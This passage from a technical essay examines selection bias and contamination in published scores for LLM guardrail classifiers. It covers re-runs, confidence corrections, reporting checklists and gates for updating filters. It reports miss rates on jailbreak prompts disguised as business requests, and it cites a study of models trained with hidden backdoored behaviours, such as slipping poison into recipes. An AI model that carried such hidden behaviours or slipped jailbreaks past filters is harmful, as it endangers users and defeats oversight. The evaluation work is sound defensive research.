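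Contamination is possible because the public prompts were online before some of the guardrails came out, though Young acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new and public prompts could also differ greatly in difficulty. The new ones disguise their purpose as business, research or customer service, while many public ones are blunt. Detection rates also vary widely between public datasets. On average, the ten guardrails missed 46% of a set of jailbreaks collected online in 2022 and 2023, but only 8% to 24% of the prompts in each JailbreakBench category. Both datasets had been available for years, so availability alone doesn't make prompts easy to detect.

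The labels may also affect the result. In one of the new prompts, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guardrail whose policy covers only openly harmful requests could reasonably let this one through. Young also wrote the prompts to test attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, so the 33.8% isn't an estimate of performance on ordinary traffic.

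### When someone else runs the same detector

An independent re-run can show whether a developer's score holds up, but only if the benchmark, labels and threshold rule match. Moon and colleagues did this for three intrusion detectors. They ran the released models, then retrained each detector five times with its own code. This table gives precision by each detector's own scoring method, with recall close to 100% throughout:

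| Detector and computer | Released model | Average of five retrained models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace, CADETS | 93.8% | 76.4% | 70.1% to 83.8% |
| MAGIC, CADETS | 94.4% | 85.5% | 69.9% to 94.0% |
| Flash, CADETS | 92.8% | 86.7% | 81.6% to 98.7% |
| Flash, THEIA | 98.9% | 86.7% | 73.9% to 96.3% |

The released model beat all five retrained ones in three of the four comparisons. If the released model were just another training run, this would happen less than 2% of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. The developers may have released the best of several runs, although differences in software or hardware could also explain the result. The released models do achieve these scores on the test data, but someone who retrains one of these detectors should expect lower scores, and tests on new attacks might show that some of the released model's advantage was luck.

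Fomin, Young and *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* all test language-model guardrails on new collections of prompts instead of repeating a developer's own benchmark at the developer's threshold. A low score in one of these tests therefore doesn't show that the developer's score was inflated.

The re-runs also give conflicting results. In the first, Llama-Guard-3-1B has an F1 of exactly zero on all three jailbreak sets. The researchers explain that its policy doesn't cover attempts to override a model's instructions, but an error in the set-up seems a more likely cause. One of the three sets draws on AdvBench, HarmBench and similar lists of plainly harmful requests, which the policy does cover. Fomin found that the larger 8B version flagged 97.4% of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and in Young's tests the 1B version flagged 58% of the harmful prompts.

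The wording around a prompt can change a guardrail's accuracy. When Young tried seven prompt templates with five guardrails, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. Results also depend on the benchmark. Harsh and colleagues found that Qwen's guard flagged about 46% of harmless prompts, compared with about 9% in Young's study. Anyone checking a published score has to use the developer's template, policy, threshold and data before attributing any difference to selection.

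### How to divide a gap into its parts

The total gap between a published score and performance on new kinds of data can be split by running the same frozen classifier on additional test sets. Let A be its score on the original test set, B its score on a fresh sample from the same source, and C its score on a new source. Then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

This split extends the one Recht and colleagues used for the rebuilt image test sets. It also allows for contamination, which inflates A but should not affect B. Apart from sampling error, A − B therefore measures selection bias and contamination together, and B − C measures distribution shift, including any difference in how the two sources define harm.

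The developer can separate contamination from selection bias by searching the training data for exact or near matches to items in the original test set, removing those items from the test set and rescoring the rest. If the score falls almost to B, contamination probably explains most of the difference between A and B. If it hardly changes, selection bias is the more likely cause. This method is approximate because the search may miss paraphrases and the removed items may have been unusually easy. Scoring a classifier that never trained on those items would show whether they are easier. The fresh sample needs the same search, since its items may also be in the training data.

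The developer has to keep the threshold fixed and should compare recall and the false positive rate separately. Otherwise, a change in the share of harmless prompts can create an apparent gap, as it did for LlamaGuard-3-8B.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* reports that Google's Gemma-2B had an F1 of 0.795 when it was trained on four sources of jailbreaks and tested on five others. When it was trained on a mixture of all nine sources, its F1 on the same test prompts was 0.997. The paper presents the second result as a test on held-out sources, but both training sets come from the same collection, and a random 70% of the mixture was assigned to training. About 70% of the test prompts should therefore have been in the training data.

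The rise from 0.795 to 0.997 comes partly from memorised prompts and partly from the legitimate benefit of training on similar ones. Scoring the roughly 1,000 test prompts that weren't in the mixed training set would help separate the two effects. Mamba's strong results on these five sources may have the same problem, since its jailbreak training data probably included them too.

Measuring a small selection bias takes a lot of fresh data. With 200 harmful prompts in each set and a recall near 90%, the difference between A and B has a standard error of two to three points, so a bias of four points could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 fresh harmful prompts, the standard error of the fresh score would fall to 0.7 points, and most of the remaining error would come from the original score. Averaging the difference over many guardrails would help less if the guardrails all make mistakes on the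 same prompts.

Very few studies of language-model guardrails allow such a division. The Mamba re-selection isolates the choice of checkpoint, but it covers only one model, whose late checkpoints were almost equally good at detecting jailbreaks. Fomin's experiment isolates a change of source, and Young's comparison mixes several causes. Subramanian and colleagues' test of their multi-turn probe comes closest to the first step. None of these studies takes a guardrail with a published score, draws a new sample from the original source, and checks both the original test set and the new sample for overlap with the training data.

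## Estimating the chosen classifier's performance without the bias

A fresh test set is the simplest remedy for selection bias. A developer without one can still correct the chosen classifier's score, but only with some information about the rejected candidates.

### A test set opened once

The developer first freezes everything that affects a verdict, including the checkpoint, threshold, prompt template and any text cleaning. They then run the classifier once on the test set and report the result, whatever it is. This estimates how the shipped classifier will perform on new data from the same source. The method works for any number of candidates, even if they were designed in response to earlier scores.

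In the running example, suppose the winning checkpoint flagged 188 of the 200 harmful validation prompts, or 94%. The developer collects 200 fresh harmful prompts, and the checkpoint flags 180 of them. The new estimate is 90%, with an exact binomial 95% interval from 85.0% to 93.8%. The filter could therefore miss from 620 to 1,500 out of 10,000 harmful prompts. Narrowing the interval to about one percentage point either side would take roughly 3,500 fresh harmful prompts.

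Like the certified thresholds, the interval assumes independent prompts, so it would be too narrow for 200 prompts written from 20 templates.

Setting prompts aside for testing leaves fewer for choosing, but this usually lowers the chosen checkpoint's true recall only slightly. In the earlier case, the 20 true recalls have a standard deviation of 1 point around 90%, and the sampling errors correlate at 0.8. Choosing on 200 harmful prompts then gives a checkpoint with a true recall of 91.4% on average, and choosing on 400 gives 91.6%. A developer with 400 harmful prompts who sets half of them aside therefore loses about 0.2 points of recall and gains an unbiased estimate.

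If the developer dislikes the result and goes back to improve the filter, the next version needs a new test set.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses every labelled example for both choosing and testing, though never for both at once:

1. Divide the labelled data into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside and run the whole development procedure on the other four, including training, choosing a checkpoint and setting the threshold.
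3. Score the winner on the part that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the test data, and average the five scores.
5. Run the procedure once more on all the data and ship the result.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on random data where no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by ordinary cross-validation and reported the best score. The reported error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one kind and in 38% for the other. Nested cross-validation gave estimates close to the true error. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, also recommend treating selection as part of training and repeating it in every fold.

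The average estimates the performance of the selection procedure rather than the shipped model, because each of the five rounds may choose a different classifier. Each classifier is trained on only 80% of the data, so the average probably understates performance slightly. The training sets overlap, so the five scores aren't independent and an ordinary error bar tends to be too narrow.

A program also has to be able to repeat the procedure. If an engineer designed the filter after reading mistakes from all five parts, the test parts have already influenced the design. For a large guardrail, five extra training searches may cost more than collecting new prompts.

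A version that takes less compute, called cross-fitting, works when the checkpoints already exist and none was trained on the validation prompts. The developer chooses a checkpoint on one half of the prompts, scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In the example above, this would give 91.1% on average, slightly below the 91.4% for the checkpoint chosen on all 200 harmful prompts, because choosing on 100 prompts is less reliable.

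### A checkpoint chosen over 200 splits

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used repeated splitting in a less conventional way. They trained adapters, small add-ons that make a language model describe a hidden behaviour it has learned, such as switching to French when a trigger appears. Their main metric is the share of 100 questions for which at least one of five answers names the behaviour.

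The researchers saved eight checkpoints for each behaviour. They recognised that choosing the best one on the same 100 questions used to report its score would be a form of training on the test set. So they split the questions in half at random 200 times, picked the best checkpoint on one half each time, and scored it on the other. They planned to report the checkpoint that was picked most often, but they published its score on all 100 questions. They defend this by noting that the average held-out score was within 0.003 of the published one for every behaviour.

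That agreement is weak evidence. If one checkpoint wins nearly every split, its average score over many random halves has to match its score on the full set, apart from the randomness of the splits. This holds whether the checkpoint is really better or just lucky on these 100 questions. With 200 splits and a score of 66%, that randomness shifts the average by about 0.003.

If the eight checkpoints were equally good, with a score of 66% and a correlation of 0.8, the earlier formula implies that choosing the best would inflate its score by about 3 points. The actual bias is probably smaller, because checkpoints from early and late in training are likely to differ in quality. The choice also used one answer per question instead of five, so only part of any luck would carry over to the reported score. The new adapters averaged 66% and the older method 39%, a gap too large for this bias to change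 the main conclusion.

The team made one exception, for a model trained to slip poison into fish recipes. Step 125 was chosen in 156 of 200 splits, but the team kept step 25 because its self-reports described the behaviour in more general terms. This didn't inflate the main metric, since step 125 scored 99% and step 25 was within a point of that. But the paper also counts how many self-reports are general, and on this behaviour the new method led the older one by nine to one. That lead may be inflated, because the team had kept the checkpoint for its general self-reports. Writing another 100 questions would have been an easy way to check both results, because the questions don't depend on the behaviour.

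### A lower limit that covers every candidate

Without fresh data, the developer can calculate a confidence limit for the performance of each candidate classifier. If the limits are conservative enough to all hold at once, the limit for the chosen classifier is valid no matter which candidate is chosen.

The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the allowed chance of error by the number of candidates. For 20 checkpoints and 95% confidence, each checkpoint gets 5%/20, or 0.25%. Suppose again that the winner flagged 188 of 200 harmful prompts. These are the exact lower limits on its recall for different numbers of candidates:

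| Candidates | Lower limit on recall, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% |
| 20 | 87.7% |
| 100 | 86.5% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% |

The uncorrected lower limit of 90.5% is wrong, since the true recall is 90%. The correction requires only the chosen classifier's score and the number of candidates, and it holds however strongly the candidates' errors correlate. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a generous guess at that number lowers the limit only slightly.

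The limit of 87.7% is higher than the 85.8% that a classifier would get by flagging 180 of 200 fresh prompts. This can happen because the best of 20 equally good, independent checkpoints scores, on average, 1.87 standard errors above its true rate. Bonferroni subtracts 2.81 standard errors, which puts the limit about 0.9 standard errors below the true rate, compared with 1.64 for a fresh test set of the same size. If the checkpoints' errors correlate at 0.8, the winner will flag only about 184 prompts, and the corrected limit falls to 85.1%. A developer who has every checkpoint's verdict on every prompt can estimate the correlation and, in this case, subtract about 2.4 standard errors instead of 2.81.

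Bonferroni makes the same allowance for a hopeless candidate as for a close rival. The zoom correction, which Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, introduced, allows mainly for candidates that could plausibly have won. Its simplest version finds the lower limit as follows:

1. Calculate the Bonferroni margin for all the candidates.
2. Find the candidate furthest behind the winner. If it trails by no more than four margins, stop and use the current margin.
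3. Otherwise, drop that candidate, reduce the error allowance by a small amount that depends on the gap, and recalculate the margin for the rest.

The upper limit uses the same steps with two margins instead of four. If the chosen classifier scores far better than the others, the interval approaches the ordinary uncorrected one.

For 20 checkpoints and 200 harmful prompts, the two-sided Bonferroni margin is about 6.4 points. The simple zoom correction therefore leaves the lower limit unchanged unless some checkpoint trails the chosen one by more than about 26 points. If 15 of the 20 were very early checkpoints that trailed by 50 points, the margin would fall to about 5.5 points, the same as with only five candidates. A guardrail's late checkpoints usually differ by much less, so the simple correction rarely helps with them. Zrnic and Fithian also give a version that uses the correlations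 between errors and can produce considerably narrower intervals.

### Intervals for the candidate that actually won

Bonferroni and zoom intervals are reliable on average over all the candidates that might have won. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) shows that these intervals can be much less reliable when the wrong candidate wins. In the paper's simulation, one candidate's true value was four standard errors better than the rest. The 90% Bonferroni interval contained the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when an inferior candidate had won. The uncorrected interval never contained it in those cases. A developer in that position would ship an inferior filter and be too confident in it.

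Conditional inference addresses this by finding which values of the true recall are plausible given that this candidate won. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's score follows a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The developer keeps the values of true recall for which the observed score would not be unusually high or low on that curve.

The interval depends heavily on the runner-up's score. If the winner has a recall of 94% on 200 harmful prompts and the runner-up has 90%, the 95% lower limit is about 89.8%, close to the uncorrected limit. If the runner-up has 93.5%, only one prompt behind, the lower limit drops to about 67%. A checkpoint known to have scored above 93.5% could plausibly have scored 94% under a very wide range of true recalls. Zrnic and Fithian note that these intervals therefore have infinite length on average. A hybrid method by Andrews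 and colleagues limits their length by combining them with a simultaneous interval.

Adding some randomness to the choice also helps. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) pick the winner at random, strongly favoring candidates with higher scores. The developer sets how much quality to give up on average. In their first example, the standard conditional intervals were almost six times as long as theirs. Splitting the data gave intervals of similar length but chose worse candidates, and the zoom correction did not have the right coverage for the winning candidate. The developer has to plan this before choosing, because the method doesn't apply to a checkpoint already picked for its top score.

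### Correcting the score itself

A lower limit is useful for a safety guarantee, but a developer planning how many reviewers to hire wants the best single estimate. Shrinkage provides such an estimate by moving the winner's score towards the average of all the candidates. If the 20 checkpoints' measured recalls average 90% with a standard deviation of 1.38 points, their variance is 1.9. When errors correlate at 0.8, sampling error specific to each checkpoint accounts for 0.9 of this, leaving 1.0 for real differences. About 53% of the winner's lead over the average is therefore real, and a score of 92.6% shrinks to 91.4%, as Hu and Tang's formula predicts.

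The bootstrap estimates the bias by imitating the choice many times:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, and keep all 20 checkpoints' verdicts on each prompt together.
2. Find the winner on this resample, and subtract its score on the original prompts from its score on the resample.
3. Repeat many times, average the differences and subtract the average from the published score.

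The bootstrap corrects too little when candidates are nearly tied, because it treats the measured scores as the true ones, and measured scores are more spread out than true ones. For 20 equally good, independent checkpoints, Hu and Tang's formula implies that the bootstrap removes only about 71% of the bias. The average corrected score would be about 91.2%, when the true recall is 90%. Drawing smaller resamples can fix this in theory, but the corrected score then depends on how small they are.

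Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared these and other corrections for randomised experiments in which a company tries several treatments and adopts the best. They distinguish three quantities. In the example with true recalls 1 point apart, the selection bias is 1.2 points. The best checkpoint in the group has a true recall of 91.9% on average, so the winner's score of 92.6% exceeds it by 0.7 points. The remaining 0.5 points are the regret, which is the recall the developer loses by not finding the best checkpoint.

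In the main simulations, with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, the best way to handle selection bias depended on how much the treatments differed. Cross-fitting did best when the treatments were equal or similar. Leaving the score uncorrected did best when the difference was large, at 0.8 standard deviations of an individual outcome. The bootstrap did best for small and moderate differences when the aim was to estimate the value of the best treatment instead of the chosen one. None of the corrections gave lower regret than picking the highest raw score on all the data, so a developer can correct the estimate without changing which checkpoint to ship.

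A difference of 0.8 standard deviations was about two to four standard errors in those simulations. For two checkpoints tested on 200 harmful prompts, with errors that correlate at 0.8, two to four standard errors corresponds to a true difference in recall of 2.4 to 5.4 points. Late checkpoints will often differ by less, which favours cross-fitting. The comparison is only approximate, because checkpoints are tested on the same prompts, whereas each treatment in a randomised experiment has its own participants.

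### SIREN, a correction for prompt search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a correction called SIREN for language models whose prompts a program has tuned automatically. It starts once the search is over and a shortlist of candidates is frozen, and it uses examples that the search never saw:

1. Split the examples at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on the first half and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
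3. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

The interval comes from a bootstrap that randomly reweights the examples. It accounts for how each example affects both the choice of classifier and the final score, without repeating the search.

In simulations with 100 to 2,000 examples and up to ten candidates, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93.9% to 95.9% of the time. In another simulation, with 500 examples and equally good candidates, reporting the best score overstated performance by 1.5 points with 3 candidates, 3.7 with 20 and 4.0 with 50, while SIREN was off by at most 0.3 points on average. In a comparison of two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and one with 3, the system with 50 had the higher reported score 94% of the time.

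The team then tested SIREN on maths and law questions with 11 open models, two search methods and four search budgets. The best score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the team's reference value on average, depending on the subject and search method, and SIREN was within 0.2 points of that value.

However, these gaps don't measure selection bias, because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture. The weights in these experiments are almost equal, with a candidate that scores 94% getting only about 4% more weight than one that scores 90%. SIREN therefore estimates roughly the average performance of the shortlist, which the best candidate should beat even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the best score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24.

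The default settings would therefore give the wrong figure to a developer who ships the top checkpoint. In the example where the chosen checkpoint has a true recall of 91.4%, SIREN would estimate about 90%. Concentrating the weights on the top candidate would bring the estimate closer to the shipped checkpoint's performance, but it makes the intervals less reliable. When the method picked the winner in each split, coverage fell to 89.8% for candidates that were close but not equal. Softer weights kept coverage between 93.7% and 96.0%.

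### Why the losing candidates matter

A developer can't determine how much to subtract from the winner's score using that score alone, so every correction needs some information about the other candidates. Bonferroni requires knowing an upper bound on the number of candidates. Zoom, shrinkage, the bootstrap and SIREN use the other candidates' scores, and conditional inference needs at least the runner-up's. Saving 20 checkpoints' verdicts on 1,200 prompts takes only 24,000 yes-or-no entries, so developers have little reason to discard them.

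All of these corrections also assume that the list of candidates didn't depend on the scores being corrected, so they don't account for adaptive overfitting. Thresholdout and the Ladder can limit it, but only if the developer uses them from the start.

### Which method to use

A team with several thousand harmful prompts should set some aside as a test set and leave them unused until it has chosen a classifier. With 4,000 prompts, it could choose the classifier on 1,000 and test it on the other 3,000, which gives a margin of error of about one percentage point either side at a recall of 90%. This method is the easiest to explain and relies on the fewest assumptions.

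If a team has only 60 harmful prompts and tests on half of them, a filter that catches 27 of 30 has a 95% interval for its catch rate from 73.5% to 97.9%. The team may do better to make fewer choices that require harmful prompts. It could keep the last checkpoint and set the threshold on harmless prompts alone, as with the certified thresholds. It could then test on all 60 harmful prompts, and catching 54 of them would give an interval from 79.5% to 96.2%. If the checkpoints seem to differ enough for the choice to matter, the team can choose one using all 60 prompts and report a cross-fitted estimate with a Bonferroni limit.

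If nobody knows how the classifier was developed, only fresh data can give a reliable estimate of its performance. Teams often face this problem when they inherit a filter whose validation prompts have been in use for years. An outsider who can't collect fresh data can assume a deliberately high number of candidates and use the Bonferroni limit, but that limit fails if earlier scores influenced which candidates were tried next.

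## What an honest report contains

When a developer doesn't report how many candidates it tried, readers have to guess. A short report can prevent this, and the developer already has most of the necessary information on file.

### Seven things to report

1. Which data chose the checkpoint, the threshold, the prompt and the policy wording. This exposes choices made on the test set. Developers should answer for each choice separately, because choosing a checkpoint on validation data doesn't help if the threshold came from the test results.
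2. How many candidates the team tried, including the ones it abandoned. This exposes selection bias in the validation score and lets a reader work out a Bonferroni limit. The report should also say whether the team designed later candidates after seeing earlier scores, since the limit then fails.
3. When the team froze the threshold, and how many harmless items it used to set it. The date exposes a threshold fitted to the test data. The number exposes one whose false positive rate is largely accidental. Moon and colleagues took an intrusion detector whose threshold was the highest score in a day of harmless activity. Setting the threshold on small random samples of that day instead raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, with the same detector and the same test data.
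4. How often anyone scored the test set, counting earlier versions of the filter. This exposes a test set that has turned into a validation set.
5. Counts and intervals for misses and for false positives. These expose sampling error, and they let readers recalculate the results for a different share of harmful prompts. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* (2025), a medical review, found that many studies gave too few figures for the reviewers to reconstruct the counts.
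6. Validation and test results side by side. A large drop points to selection bias or to a difference between the two sets. A small drop proves little if each set has only 200 harmful prompts.
7. A result on data that the team collected after freezing the filter. Prompts written after that date can't have influenced any choice, so a fall in performance may expose contamination or distribution shift that the original test set hides.

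### The same filter, reported twice

In the running example, suppose the developer sets each checkpoint's threshold to flag 50 of the 1,000 harmless validation prompts, and the winning checkpoint flags 188 of the 200 harmful ones.

A misleading report might read: "On held-out data, our filter catches 94% of harmful prompts, with a false positive rate of 5%." Both figures are true. The table shows what the sentence leaves out, with invented dates and later results:

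| | Misleading report | Sound report |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind each choice | Not stated | Validation set for checkpoint and threshold; one labelling policy, written before training |
| Candidates | Not stated | 20 checkpoints, one threshold rule |
| Date of freezing | Not stated | 3 March |
| Runs on the test set | Not stated | One, on 10 March |
| Validation results | 6% missed, 5% false positives | 12 of 200 missed, 50 of 1,000 false positives |
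| Test: misses | None given | 20 of 200: 10.0% (6.2% to 15.0%) |
| Test: false positives | None given | 56 of 1,000: 5.6% (4.3% to 7.2%) |
| New prompts from April: misses | None given | 20 of 100: 20.0% (12.7% to 29.2%) |
| New prompts from April: false positives | None given | 72 of 1,000: 7.2% (5.7% to 9.0%) |

The ranges are exact 95% intervals. The validation results have none because an ordinary interval would ignore the choice among 20 checkpoints.

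The sound report makes the filter look worse, but it is much more useful to a customer. The miss rate in April is 20%, twice the rate on the test set and a difference of more than two standard errors, so the kind of attack has probably changed. Someone who saw only the misleading report would expect 6% of harmful prompts to get through and might later blame the whole rise from 6% to 20% on new attacks.

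### Rules from intrusion detection and medicine

Moon and colleagues turned the findings of their audit of intrusion detectors into six requirements called STRICT:

- Strict labels: an alert counts as correct only if the flagged item itself carries an attack label. Credit for nearby items goes in a separate figure.
- Top-B budgets: the developer reports how many attacks the detector finds within preset numbers of alerts, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, and gives its results at the real threshold separately.
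- Replicated members: the developer trains the detector several times and reports the average, an interval, and the best and worst runs. The best run alone is not enough.
- Independent selection: before testing, the developer declares how they will choose the checkpoint, settings and threshold, and which data they will use. Test labels can play no part.
- Chronological splits: the training data come before the validation data in time, and the validation data before the test data.
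- Transparent scores: the developer releases every item's score from every run, with the labels and a cryptographic hash, so that others can repeat the calculations.

Anyone applying STRICT rates each requirement as satisfied, violated, partial, not established or not applicable. If a paper doesn't explain how its developers chose a checkpoint, that requirement is rated "not established" rather than satisfied or violated. This seems right for guardrail reports too, because such omissions are common and usually innocent.

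Moon and colleagues applied the scheme to their own study and found that it fully met only the first three requirements. For example, they had inherited settings from an earlier software package and couldn't find out how its developers had chosen them.

STRICT requires more than the seven items above do about repeated training and raw scores, but it doesn't require the number of candidates or the number of runs on the test set. Without the number of test-set runs, a reader can't tell whether the declared procedure was the first one the team tested or the tenth.

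Medical researchers have had a similar list, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD), since 2003. It now has 30 items, and item 12a requires researchers to define each test's cutoff, justify it, and say whether they set it in advance or explored several. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that the rule is needed because of the same bias that Levis and colleagues measured in depression screening. Their example of good practice is a study of bowel cancer screening that used a cutoff of 50 ng/ml because the Dutch national programme was expected to use it.

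The rule lets researchers explore cutoffs as long as they label the result, so that readers know which accuracy figures need confirmation. Other items cover the planned sample size, the full table of test results against true diagnoses, confidence intervals, and registration of the study.

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) adapted STARD for AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, adding or changing 18 items after consulting more than 240 people. Researchers must now also describe how they trained, validated and tested the model, and give the size of each dataset. If they tested it on outside data, they must assess how those data differ from their own. As with STRICT, no item explicitly requires them to report how many models they tried.

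Researchers can leave parts of a checklist blank. One research team filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* with page references for the cutoffs and the datasets, but left the lines for planned sample size, registration and study protocol blank.

### What guardrail reports disclose

Mozilla's any-guardrail is a library that gives developers a common interface to many guardrails. Its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* page describes the information stored with every score. One field records the threshold policy, which distinguishes an F1 at the best possible threshold from an F1 at 0.5. Another records whether Mozilla measured the score or copied it from a publication. A third is for contamination warnings. The software treats two scores as comparable only if they have the same dataset version, labels, metric, threshold policy and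 test program.

The *WildGuard* page shows why the warning is useful. WildGuard has an F1 of 0.956 on WildGuardMix and between 0.81 and 0.86 on three other datasets. The first score carries a warning because WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix. The documentation seems to use "contamination" for any guardrail trained on the dataset, even if Mozilla tested it on a different part, so the warning may not mean that the test examples were in the training data.

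The *HarmAug-Guard* page has a similar pattern, with 0.958 on WildGuardMix and between 0.81 and 0.88 on the same three datasets. Its contamination column is blank, which could mean either that someone checked and found no contamination or that nobody checked. Both pages also list every dataset version as "unspecified", so the software could treat scores from two different versions as comparable.

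Neither page gives counts or intervals, so readers can't easily tell how uncertain the rates are. For example, WildGuard's false positive rate is 1.2% on XSTest, a set of prompts that look more dangerous than they are. If Mozilla used all 250 of XSTest's safe prompts, WildGuard flagged three, and the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 3.5%.

Company reports vary more. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models that take a written policy as input and classify whether a text breaks it, so the policy's wording is part of the classifier. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, tests the same two models and many others, including several from NVIDIA.

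| | OpenAI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Where the policy wording came from | Internal policies, one of them adapted; a short handwritten prompt for ToxicChat | Written for the comparison, following OpenAI's published guide |
| Full wording published | No | Yes |
| Data used to choose the wording | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of wordings tried | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date of freezing | Not stated | Not stated |
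| Size of test sets | Not stated | 1,699, 5,083 and 450 prompts |
| Misses and false positives | F1 or accuracy only | Recall and specificity |
| Intervals | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these gaps is evidence that anyone tuned a prompt on test data. They leave readers unable to rule it out.

OpenAI reports an F1 of 79.3% for the larger model on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts. That could mean a recall of 70% with a precision of 91%, or a recall of 90% with a precision of 71%. The filter would miss three times as many harmful prompts in the first case as in the second. OpenAI also describes one small difference as not statistically significant, without giving an interval or the dataset's size.

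Harsh and colleagues measured a miss rate of 75% for GPT-OSS Safeguard on their own benchmark, much worse than either reading of OpenAI's figure. Without OpenAI's prompts, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the prompt wording and how much from the data.

Artificial Analysis discloses far more about its wording. It used the same policy for both gpt-oss-safeguard models on all three datasets and left dataset names and category hints out of its prompts, which limits how closely the wording could fit any one dataset. Recall on ToxicChat is still uncertain, despite the total of 7,232 prompts. Only about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts, or roughly 360, are toxic, so a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either side.

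Some vendors publish margins of error. TrueFoundry's *Benchmarking LLM guardrail providers* uses 400 samples per task and reports accuracy with 95% confidence intervals of plus or minus three to five percentage points. Intervals for recall would usually be wider.

### Updating a filter that is already in use

Developers revise deployed filters as attackers find new methods. They usually compare each revision with the current version on existing test data, so those data gradually become a validation set. Over time, the data also resemble current attacks less.

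NeuralTrust, a company that sells guardrails, feeds errors from production back into training and requires every release to beat its predecessor. How useful this rule is depends on how large the gain must be and which data it is measured on. If any gain on a reused benchmark is enough, some releases will pass by luck.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this happens. He defines a false improvement as an accepted update that is no better than the old model on a large locked dataset. The naive rule accepts any gain on validation data. Across five collections of classification tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates it accepted were false improvements. The share was 38% to 64% when the validation gain was half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% when the gain was above two points.

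BRIDGE is an acceptance gate, a fixed rule for deciding whether to replace the current model. It normally uses 1,800 labelled examples that played no part in training:

1. Split the examples into three equal parts.
2. Choose the best update on two of the parts, usually from 173 combinations of models and thresholds, then record its predictions and the current model's on the third.
3. Repeat until each part has served once as the third, and pool the predictions.
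4. Resample the pooled results 20,000 times and calculate the gain each time.
5. Accept an update only if the gain exceeds 0.005, or half a percentage point, in at least about 95% of the resamples.
6. After accepting, choose once more on all 1,800 examples and deploy the winner.

The deployed update can differ from the ones the gate judged, so the 95% isn't a guarantee for that update. Sunaryono checked the deployed updates on the locked data. In each of the five collections, at most 1.7% of them were false improvements.

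The gate also turns away many good updates. These are the results for 11 datasets that played no part in developing it, where a useful update is one that gains more than half a point on the locked data:

| Rule | False improvements among accepted updates | Useful updates per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Any validation gain | 19.1% | 59.5 |
| Choose on half the data, test on the other half | 3.2% | 16.2 |
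| Choose on two thirds, test on one third | 1.3% | 13.4 |
| t-test that repeats the choice in each of ten splits | 2.3% | 29.8 |
| BRIDGE | 1.1% | 24.9 |

Every rule that separates selection from evaluation does well here. BRIDGE makes better use of the labels than a simple split. It also has fewer false improvements than the t-test, but that difference could be due to chance, and the t-test accepts more useful updates.

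Even using separate data for choosing and judging matters less than requiring a clear gain. A version that used the same data for both, but kept the resampling and the half-point margin, had a rate of 2.7% on these datasets. Separation mattered more when there were more candidates. When Sunaryono expanded the list to 11,249 candidates on another group of datasets, that version's rate was 9.2%, compared with 3.4% for BRIDGE.

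The medical results are weaker than they look. None of the 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted was a false improvement, compared with 20% under the naive rule. But all of the naive rule's false improvements came from two survey programmes, and the difference is not statistically significant across the six data sources. An earlier test on the same tasks, using a different metric, had also failed the preset criterion.

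The experiments used tables of numbers and categories, not language-model filters. More importantly, each decision used a fresh draw of examples from an unchanged source, so the experiments don't show what happens when a team applies the acceptance rule to twenty revisions in a row using the same prompts, or when attackers change tactics. REUSE, which requires stronger evidence with each round, is designed for the first problem, but no acceptance rule can solve the second without new data.

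With 200 harmful prompts and recall as the metric, BRIDGE would accept an update that still catches everything the current filter catches only if it also caught at least five prompts the filter misses. Many sensible improvements would fail this test, and a team might reasonably ship some of them anyway, for instance to block an attack that is spreading. The team should then describe the update as a fix for that attack and not claim higher overall recall.

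A team can keep its old test prompts as a regression set to check that a revision hasn't broken anything, but it shouldn't publish the score on them as an estimate of performance. To estimate performance, it needs new prompts for each major release. It should run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same new prompts, each at its own frozen threshold. Otherwise, a change in how hard the attacks are could hide a real improvement or be mistaken for one.

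### Objections to disclosure and locked test sets

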